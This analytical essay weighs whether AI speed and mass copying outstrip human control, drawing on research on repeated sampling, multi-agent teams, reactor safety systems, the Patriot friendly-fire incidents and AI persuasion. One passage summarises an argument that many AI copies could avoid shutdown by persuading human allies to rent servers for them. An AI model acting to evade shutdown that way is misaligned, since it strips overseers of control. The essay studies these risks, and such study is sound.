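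His two advantages also compete for the same chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic launched the fast mode for Opus 4.6 at up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. For the price of running one fast copy, a customer could run 15 ordinary ones, which together would write six times as much. The fast copy is worth the money only if the steps have to follow one another or somebody is waiting for the answer. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, and the price of a million output tokens in fast mode has since fallen from $150 with Opus 4.6 to $40 with the later Opus 5.5.

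### What copying adds to hiring

Besides saving on recruitment and training, a company that copies an agent gets equally skilled copies and can easily reduce their number. A hundred new engineers will vary in skill, and if the work runs out, the company has to keep paying them or lay them off. A hundred new copies of an agent are each as skilled as the first, and the company can start them within minutes, stop them that evening and pay nothing overnight. When the developer improves the model, every copy improves at once, whereas a course helps only the engineers who take it.

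Copies of an AI system are easy to stop only while their owner controls the computers they run on. Karnofsky argues that a large population of AI systems trying to avoid shutdown could probably do so, for example by persuading human allies to rent servers for them. This would require much more than the ability to be copied.

Copying also changes what a company gets for doubling its resources. Let T be the compute spent on training a model and I the compute spent on running it. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as much running compute gives twice as much output, because it runs twice as many copies. The second is that developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. They can train a model longer so that it needs less computing to do a task, or train it less and let it make more attempts. If ten times the training compute saves a factor of 10<sup>c</sup> in running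 compute, then

output is proportional to I × T<sup>c</sup>.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer who doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it can run twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient. A company that doubles its human staff gets about twice the output, unless the new people also invent better methods.

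In an imaginary economy where AI systems make the chips they run on, this leads to accelerating growth. Every doubling of the chips and the training compute multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>c</sup>. The essay calls many of its assumptions unrealistic, such as chips that never wear out. Training compute can usually be traded against running compute over only a few factors of ten, and at some point more training no longer improves the result. The basic formula also ignores that selling much more of something tends to lower its price. The argument is a convincing reason to expect some increasing returns, but it is much weaker as a forecast of how long they would last.

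### What limits the number of copies

The main limit is hardware, which, unlike software, can't be copied freely, as the researcher Carl Shulman points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*. The shortage of chips shows in how companies restrict access to their fast services. OpenAI plans to widen access to Ultrafast as its capacity grows. Xiaomi offered its fast model for two weeks, to approved applicants only, and capped each chat session at 30 minutes.

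Chips also need electricity. A Cerebras wafer draws about 25 kilowatts and has 44 gigabytes of memory, according to Xie and colleagues. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 23 wafers, which would draw 575 kilowatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that the largest training runs will draw gigawatts by 2030, close to the average consumption of a large city.

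The price of running a copy varies widely. At Vercel's listed price of $100 per million output tokens, a copy of GPT-6 Astra that writes without pause in fast mode costs about $30 an hour, comparable to many people's wages. A million copies would cost about $265 billion a year. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, an older and smaller model, costs $1.10 per million tokens under ideal conditions, which comes to 46 cents an hour per copy and $4 billion a year for a million copies. A developer running its own model pays the operating costs rather than the list price, but it also gives up the revenue it could earn by using the same chips to serve customers.

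More chips won't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. An experienced hospital nurse knows which doctor answers the phone at night and which alarm goes off whenever someone opens a certain door. New copies of a model don't know these things, no matter how many are running. Someone has to tell them, or a copy has to work there long enough to find out, and running faster doesn't make a night at the hospital any shorter. But once one copy has learned something like this and recorded it, all the others can read the note, while every new nurse has to learn the ward for herself.

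## What many attempts by identical copies are worth

Someone who can run thousands of copies can set many of them to the same problem and keep the best answer. Fifty simultaneous attempts take only as long as the slowest one, so extra copies raise the chance of success without adding much time. How much they raise it depends on how much the attempts differ and whether there is a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

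If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time fails fifty times in a row with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. Fifty attempts therefore include at least one success about 92% of the time.

Copies of one model are not independent in the way the formula needs. They have the same parameters, and their answers differ only because the program picks each token partly at random. On any single problem, each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, but that chance varies between problems and can be zero. Suppose a model gets 5% of its attempts right over a set of 100 problems. If its chance is 5% on every problem, fifty attempts at each should solve about 92 of them. If its chance is 10%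 on half the problems and zero on the rest, fifty attempts at each should solve about 50. And if it always solves five problems and never the other 95, fifty attempts at each still solve only five.

### Hundreds of attempts and an automatic check

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much repeated attempts could improve the models of that time. Each attempt started from the same instructions, and the model never saw its earlier attempts. To estimate the success rate for k attempts, the researchers made a larger number N, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts drawn at random would include a correct one:

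1 − (ways to choose k from the N − c failures) / (ways to choose k from all N).

If one attempt in 250 is correct, for example, a random draw of 50 includes it 20% of the time.

The best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems that users had reported in published software. Each problem comes with unit tests, short programs that run the repaired code and check what it does. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. With five attempts per problem, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with one attempt per problem for $51.

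These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if every attempt at every problem had the same independent chance of success. With a 15.9% chance each time, five attempts would have solved 58% of the problems and 250 would have solved practically all of them. The gap was wider on a set of competition programming problems, where the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The same calculation gives 86% for 10,000 attempts. Another family of models, Pythia, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

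The results also depended on the tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, Brown and colleagues found that the same code could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, though leaving those problems out changed little. Math word problems posed a bigger difficulty because they had no automatic check. A small Llama model produced the right answer at least once on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts and on 98.4% with 10,000, but something then had to choose one answer. The researchers tried having another model score the answers and taking the most common answer, which fails when the right one turns up only once in a thousand attempts. The best method improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same increase in attempts.

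### When the check lets wrong answers through

A verifier, meaning whatever checks the answers, can also be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this puts a limit on repeated attempts that no budget can overcome. (Kapoor and Narayanan published their normal-technology essay the following year.)

Suppose that 5% of attempts are right, and that the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and all of them pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, about 48 pass too. Only about 51% of the accepted answers are right. If f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

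p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. With fifty independent attempts, the verifier accepts at least one answer 99% of the time, and at least one attempt is right 92% of the time. But a user who takes the first accepted answer still gets a right one only about half the time. A better model or a stricter verifier would help:

| Attempts that are right | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers | Accepts 0.5% | Accepts 0.05% |
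|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% of accepted answers are right | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Stroebl and colleagues looked for this effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each set's original tests as the verifier, and a much larger hidden set of tests to check which of the accepted programs worked. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the original tests, and some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited attempts.

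The researchers then counted the harm from faulty programs that passed. If each did four times as much harm as a working program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined in detail, even if attempts cost nothing. Further attempts made things worse, whereas in the worked example they are merely useless. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be faulty. For some families of models this shift was much slower, and more attempts were worthwhile.

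The best number of attempts will differ for today's models and for larger tasks, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies whenever some wrong answers pass the check. It doesn't apply to a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, although somebody still has to make sure that the statement it checked is the one they cared about.

A second verifier can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If each verifier independently accepts 5% of wrong answers, both accept only 0.25% of them, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 51% to about 95%. If both accept the same wrong answers, the share stays at 51%.

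### Models that make the same mistakes

A second verifier from another company may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The study compared this agreement only with random choice, so some of it may be due to questions with wrong answers that also tempt people. Shared errors matter in practice whatever their cause. A model used to grade the others overrated those weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

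A formula from survey statistics converts such agreement into an effective number of independent workers. If N workers agree with one another to a degree ρ, which runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete agreement, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, thirty copies are worth 1.9, and no number of copies is worth more than 2. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this for teams of up to thirty copies of small open models. The copies answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own. On three sets of questions, the most that any number of debating copies could be worth was between 1.2 and 1.8.

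Some of this agreement is harmless, because copies also agree when they are all correct. But on hard math problems, debate reduced the variety of answers. Thirty copies were worth about six independent ones when each reconsidered its answer without seeing the others', but only 1.8 after a debate. Debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points from about 10%, but reconsidering alone raised it by 18, so seeing other copies' answers added nothing to the gain.

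Mixing models helped more than changing how they communicated. Using teams drawn from three families of models raised the limit on the math problems from 1.8 to 2.9. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents with different models, instructions or tools could match or beat sixteen identical ones. These were small models too, but engineers of larger systems have reached a similar conclusion, and the winner of the AI Cyber Challenge combined several methods of finding software flaws.

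### Teams that divide the work

Copies can also divide a problem among themselves instead of each attempting all of it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked in isolation and a program joined their results. In the others, the agents had a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave every team the same tools, instructions and total computing budget as the single agent.

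| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams of agents did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis because the work divides well. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator then combines the findings. In Minecraft, the player has to find a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object, in that order. Teams gave one agent the recipe, which is quick to look up, and another the inventory, which every agent could already see. They spent their budget on messages about these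 three steps and did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

The study also gives figures for "error amplification" of 17.2 for isolated agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. These are estimates of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, based on records of what the agents wrote. Averaged over all the tasks, isolated agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so isolated agents failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents.

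The experiment fixed the total budget, so its results apply to dividing a given amount of computing among several agents. An owner with spare chips could give every agent a full budget, and might accept a slightly worse result if it arrived sooner. The experiment also tested only small teams, with up to nine agents in a side experiment and no more than four elsewhere. Coordinated teams of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up only of the strong model, so variety isn't worthwhile if it means including weaker models.

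Kim and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested it on about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their three-agent team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 percentage points in the main analysis. The rule predicted that the team would win two of the comparisons, but the team lost them by 13 and 22 points. When the researchers removed the team's spending limit, it at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as much text.

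This result is weak evidence of how well a competent team would do, because the team was badly built. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the planning agent's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi report these faults themselves, and they made a repaired version but didn't put it through the full test. A single agent can't have these communication problems, since it doesn't have to give orders to another agent.

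Other 2026 experiments found that making a team bigger soon stops helping. According to *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from one model improve at first and then get worse as they grow, while the amount of text they use rises with the square of their size. On tests of logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight cut one Llama model's accuracy by 27%. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the least text per agent in teams of about eight. Human teams have long had this problem too. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

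### When numbers can replace skill

Running many copies helps most when a machine can both divide the work and check it. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write programs along with proofs that the programs do what they should. Extra computing can be used to continue the current attempt or start a new one. For an agent working alone, starting again became the better choice after about 22 calls to the model, while a team that split each proof into smaller goals did better by expanding the same attempt up to about 1,200 calls. This difference is plausible because once the machine has checked one piece of a proof, the other agents can build on it without checking it again.

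Quantity can therefore make up for a lack of quality when checking is quick and strict, when the work divides into separate pieces or a single success is enough, and when the attempts really differ. People with good tools can often use this advantage too. A programmer could start 250 attempts in the evening and, in the morning, read only the one that passed the tests. But if the tests were too poor to rely on, she would have to check all 250 programs herself.

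A human team of the same average skill would have one advantage over the copies, because its members learned different things. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and five people can each recognize 20 of them. If their training overlaps only by chance, together they find about 67. If a model recognizes 20 flaws, five copies of it find the same 20, and adding thousands more copies doesn't change that. But suppose each copy also has a separate 1% chance of finding each of the other 80. One copy would then find about 21 flaws on average, but a hundred copies together would find about 71, slightly more than the five people.

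Real people fall somewhere between these cases. Five graduates of the same course overlap by more than chance, and some people work less hard in a large group. This loss of effort is the "Ringelmann effect" in Bertalanič and Fortuna's title, named after early experiments on human labor. None of the experiments above gave the same problems to a human team, but there is some evidence that people vary more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's answers did. The five people would also leave fewer false alarms to check than a hundred copies would, if each person and each copy raised them equally often.

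## The normal-technology reply and its example, reactor control

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the speed argument in only a few sentences of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but those sentences depend on a longer argument about tools. They argue that the important property of a technology is how much power it gives people to change their surroundings. Our bodies and brains are nearly the same as those of people before modern technology, yet we can alter the planet's climate because our knowledge and tools are better. They count AI among those tools, so in their view an advance in AI also makes people more capable.

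"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that people have real limits and names one, speed, to which it attributes human defeats at chess. But it calls speed "irrelevant in most areas", and for the exceptions it relies on narrow automatic tools under human control. Its only example of such a tool is nuclear reactor control, which it mentions without explaining how it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. In many others, they expect chance to limit how well anyone can do. For example, nobody can be sure who will win a close election, however fast they think, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people already forecast about as well as anyone could.

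The reply also requires that people can keep control without approving each action, because "AI as Normal Technology" concedes that such approval rarely works in practice. Besides monitoring and circuit breakers, the paper recommends several methods from safety engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, much as a train's brakes come on when an air hose breaks. Reversible actions let a person who arrives late undo what the machine did. A system can also learn to pass uncertain or risky decisions to a person. The paper expects more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, mainly because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

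The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. Reactor control doesn't involve an enemy, so we can't infer from it whether the reply works against one.

### What the automatic shutdown does

A reactor needs automatic protection because a chain reaction can grow faster than anyone can react. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split other nuclei. Power stays constant when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. Suppose each generation is 0.1% larger than the one before and lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. One second contains 10,000 generations, so power grows by a factor of 1.001<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 22,000.

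Reactors are much slower than this in normal operation. Somewhat under 1% of the neutrons appear only after a delay, from a fraction of a second to about a minute, and operators keep the reactor in a state where the chain reaction can't sustain itself without these delayed neutrons. The same 0.1% excess then takes about a minute to nearly triple the power. This gives people some time to respond in ordinary operation, and the automatic system handles cases where the power rises too fast for them.

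In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, instruments measure the number of neutrons (which shows the power), the temperature, pressure and flow of the cooling water, and the water level in the steam generators. Engineers set a limit for each. They often install four separate sensors for one quantity and have the safety system shut the reactor down when any two pass the limit, so that one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent it. The system does this by cutting the current to the electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. Within a few seconds, the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. The design is fail-safe, because a power failure would also drop the rods.

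No operator has to approve any of this. People made the relevant decisions years earlier, when they chose the limits, and an operator can still press a button to shut the reactor down sooner.

After the chain reaction stops, the radioactive material in the core still gives off heat, about 6% of full power at first and more than 1% an hour later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. Something has to keep cooling the core, and a mistake can destroy the reactor, but the danger now develops over minutes or hours.

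This slower pace lets design rules give operators time to respond. Designers must show that the plant will stay safe for a set period after an accident, often 10 to 30 minutes, even if the operators do nothing. During that time automatic systems start the emergency pumps while the operators work out what has happened. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends the period to 72 hours by relying on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps.

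Reactor control is a real case of what the reply describes, and people have run hundreds of reactors this way for decades. But the job is unusually well suited to this arrangement. The fast tool compares a few numbers with fixed limits, and its only action is to shut the reactor down. Shutting down is nearly always safe, so engineers can choose cautious limits and accept false alarms, which cost the owner some electricity sales.

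### When the operators overrule a correct machine

Keeping people in control of the whole system works only as well as they understand it. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and about eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the automatic system dropped the control rods. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed.

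After about two minutes, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor, the right response to a leak. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and concluded that the reactor had too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of letting this tank fill. Within three minutes they shut off one pump and cut back the other. The reactor was actually losing water while steam in the circuit pushed water up into the tank, and about half of the core eventually melted.

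The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. Instead, they overrode it less than five minutes after the accident began. More time didn't help much, because more than a hundred alarms were sounding and nobody in the room had the right explanation. The leak ended only when the operators closed a backup valve after nearly two and a half hours, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived.

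Locking the operators out would also remove people who can fix problems the designers didn't plan for. That same morning, backup pumps for the steam generators started automatically but delivered no water, because somebody had left two valves closed. An operator found and opened the valves after eight minutes. But failures that no designer planned for are also the ones that people find hardest to understand in a few minutes.

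### Was chess a matter of speed?

The claim that computers win at chess because they are fast fits the machines of the 1990s fairly well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. The claim fits AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, less well. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined about 60 million.

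AlphaZero won because it was better at judging which moves deserved attention and how good the resulting positions were. This supports Schneier's explanation of chess over Narayanan and Kapoor's. But AlphaZero didn't use less computing. It ran a large neural network on specialized chips for each position, which took far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish needed. It also still considered 60,000 positions a second, far more than any person can.

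Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, later removed the search almost completely. They trained a model to judge each possible move directly, without working out the replies. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. This shows that a machine can play very strongly without looking ahead at high speed. Blitz gives players only a few minutes for a whole game, so the model might still lose to a grandmaster who has hours to think.

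Speed and numbers mattered more in training. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of chips. Someone playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to match that. The model that plays without search learned from Stockfish's assessments of positions from 10 million games, which no team of human teachers could have supplied. In both cases developers used fast, parallel computing to produce better judgment, and the finished program had that judgment even when it played slowly.

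This is a problem for the reply, because machines may still get much better than people at a task that leaves plenty of time for each decision, if they can practice it quickly and score the results. Narayanan and Kapoor have a reasonable answer elsewhere in the essay, where they point out that self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and better data. That cycle took over two decades instead of a few hours, they say, because practicing on real roads is dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so nothing about roads requires decades of practice, and AI will need less practice once it learns more from each example. That may be right, but it relies on a predicted improvement in how AI learns, which goes beyond the speed argument.

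### The same design with an enemy

The Patriot air defense system divides work between people and machines much as a reactor does. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them by how they move, and it can fire automatically or leave the decision to the crew. A ballistic missile may leave only seconds to decide, so the US Army automated the tasks that require that speed and had people supervise the system.

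During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On March 23, the software classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that targets radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. A British military inquiry found that the rules for classifying such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed if the crew had waited.

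Ten days later, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile. A commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, which was not an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the poor identification of friendly aircraft and the lack of shared information about what was in the sky. It also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and relied on crews trusting the software. Such a procedure would suit a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were only nine ballistic missile attacks. The board recommended giving operators more control.

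With so many flights, even a low error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that trusted every alarm would be right most of the time but would still shoot at about four friendly aircraft.

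A reactor's operators can accept false alarms because shutting down is safe. For a Patriot crew, both choices are dangerous, since firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may let a missile through. The crew would need time to check, and the enemy decides how much they get. Giving operators more control was sensible advice for a war with many friendly flights and few missiles, but in a war with hundreds of missiles it could cause more deaths than it prevents.

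Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI, so these losses don't refute what they wrote, but they do limit what we can infer from the reactor example. The AI Futures Project objects to the exclusion because it considers the military central to any arms race. It also points out that the US military gets its most advanced AI from companies such as OpenAI and Google, so military competition could make the government reluctant to restrict civilian AI.

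### Work that doesn't need speed until a rival has it

Competition outside war can also make speed matter, because many tasks that don't need to be done quickly still reward whoever finishes first. Suppose a client asks several architects for a proposal and will accept the first one that meets her requirements, though she doesn't need it within the hour. A firm that has an AI write its proposal in an hour and sends it out unread will beat a firm that waits until Thursday for a partner to review the draft. If the client instead opens all the proposals together on Friday, the fast firm gains much less, since it can use the extra time only to improve its proposal.

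In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a task requires superhuman speed, but that question misses the first kind of competition. Reviewing a proposal by Thursday is quick enough for the building but too slow to win the contract. They partly accept this, since they say a firm that approves every action may lose to a less safe one. But they answer that such races are old and that regulators know how to stop them, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Once a regulator makes every firm pay for its own carelessness, skipping the checks no longer gives an advantage.

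Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that careless companies can lose out even without much regulation. Of four self-driving car companies, Waymo was the most careful and did best. Cruise fell behind after it lost its license, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla was facing lawsuits. They think safety partly explains these results. This is plausible, but four companies are a small sample, and car crashes are hard to hide. An architect who sends out proposals without reading them might do well for years before anybody finds a serious mistake.

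The AI Futures Project doubts that careful organizations will set the pace, arguing that the most aggressive users decide how fast AI spreads. As evidence, it cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that such surveys often count mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, many doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys asked different questions, so both could be accurate. Neither shows whether the doctors who used AI most gained an advantage that forced others to follow.

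Regulation is also of little use against people who are already breaking the law. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow effects on jobs relies on the time organizations need to adopt a technology, but they conceded in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without going through that process. The danger from misuse then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend building many defenses throughout society instead of restricting who can get the technology. This could work, but most defenders are organizations that have to adopt those defenses first, and attackers can act in the meantime.

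### How the two sides have continued the argument

The AI Futures Project's reply is mostly about quality. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested that people are close to the limit in forecasting and persuasion, and the Project asks why the limit should happen to match current human ability. In every field, later geniuses have surpassed earlier ones, and better methods have kept raising the standard. In forecasting, for example, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts, and later tools combined many people's forecasts. This is a good reason not to treat current performance as a fixed limit, but it doesn't address whether speed matters in most work.

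Speed comes up only near the end of the reply. The AI Futures Project says that even if AI never surpasses the most capable people, we would face beings as capable as Einstein or Mozart, working many times faster than us and available in any number. That is close to the argument that began this dispute, but the AI Futures Project doesn't discuss which tasks speed would help with, or why people with fast tools couldn't keep up.

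In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think forecasting is unlike chess, where a great deal of computation can give AI "a decisive speed advantage". They argue that the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with simple tools can get nearly all the benefit of computation. They also say they never assumed human performance was fixed, since better polls and better AI can help the human team too.

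They have recently put more weight on the work before and after the part that AI speeds up. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides most intellectual jobs into deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering the result, which includes checking it and answering for it. He estimates that each is roughly a third of the work and says AI is mainly shortening the second. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast AI would then make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objects that companies designed around AI from the start might also let it do much of the deciding and checking. Narayanan calls this a key point of disagreement with his critics. If AI also did half the deciding and half the delivering instantly, the job would be three times faster. The estimate of 1.5 therefore depends on his view that people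 will keep those parts, which is what he is trying to show.

In a footnote to their guide, the authors say the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the cycle of machines designing better machines that Good described. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) similarly defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He still doubts that anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work, because the obstacles to using AI lie mostly outside the laboratory.

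That condition became more pressing in November 2026. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. Skeptics answered that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' abilities. A doubling is well short of the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind, but it makes the condition worth watching closely.

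Those who expect AI to overtake people rarely rely on speed alone. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a typical recent case, from lectures by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He thinks we could soon have billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. If he is right about their ability, the normal-technology reply fails even if speed is as unimportant as Narayanan and Kapoor say.

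### Forecasting and persuasion since 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams with simple tools. This was still holding up in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters on the same questions by scoring how far their probabilities were from what happened, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Catching up would not by itself refute the prediction, which allows AI to match people.

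Speed gives a model little advantage on a single question about an election three months away, since a human team has plenty of time too. Volume helps more, because a model can read far more news than the team and update thousands of forecasts every day. Developers can also run the model several times and average the answers, though averaging can't remove errors that all the runs share.

The authors also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The evidence has become less favorable to this prediction. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

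This refutes the prediction only if giving to charity counts as acting against one's own interest. The donors did end up with less money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, and they objected that people often donate voluntarily. Persuading someone to hand over her savings to a fraudster would be a clearer test, but it would be unethical to run. The new results do count against their broader view that human persuaders are already close to the limit, because debate champions and canvassers are the sort of trained people they had in mind.

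Writing speed may explain part of AI's success. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, found that models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, although those claims also tended to be less accurate. A person typing 40 words a minute needs five minutes to write a 200-word message, even if he already knows all the facts. A model producing 54 tokens a second needs about five seconds. A canvasser could get much of this advantage by having AI draft his messages, but if he sent whatever it wrote, he would no longer be doing the persuading himself.

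The number of copies doesn't explain why AI did better than a canvasser in a single conversation, but it would matter to a campaign that wanted to talk to a million voters in one evening. If each canvasser could manage 20 ten-minute conversations, the campaign would need 50,000 canvassers, while a company with enough chips could run a million copies at once.

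## High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms run programs that buy and sell on exchanges within millionths of a second, without a person approving each trade. The firms compete on speed, unlike the operators of a reactor's control system, and a firm often profits only if its program is faster than the others. Trading is therefore a harder test of whether people can leave the fast part of a task to narrow tools and still control the whole task.

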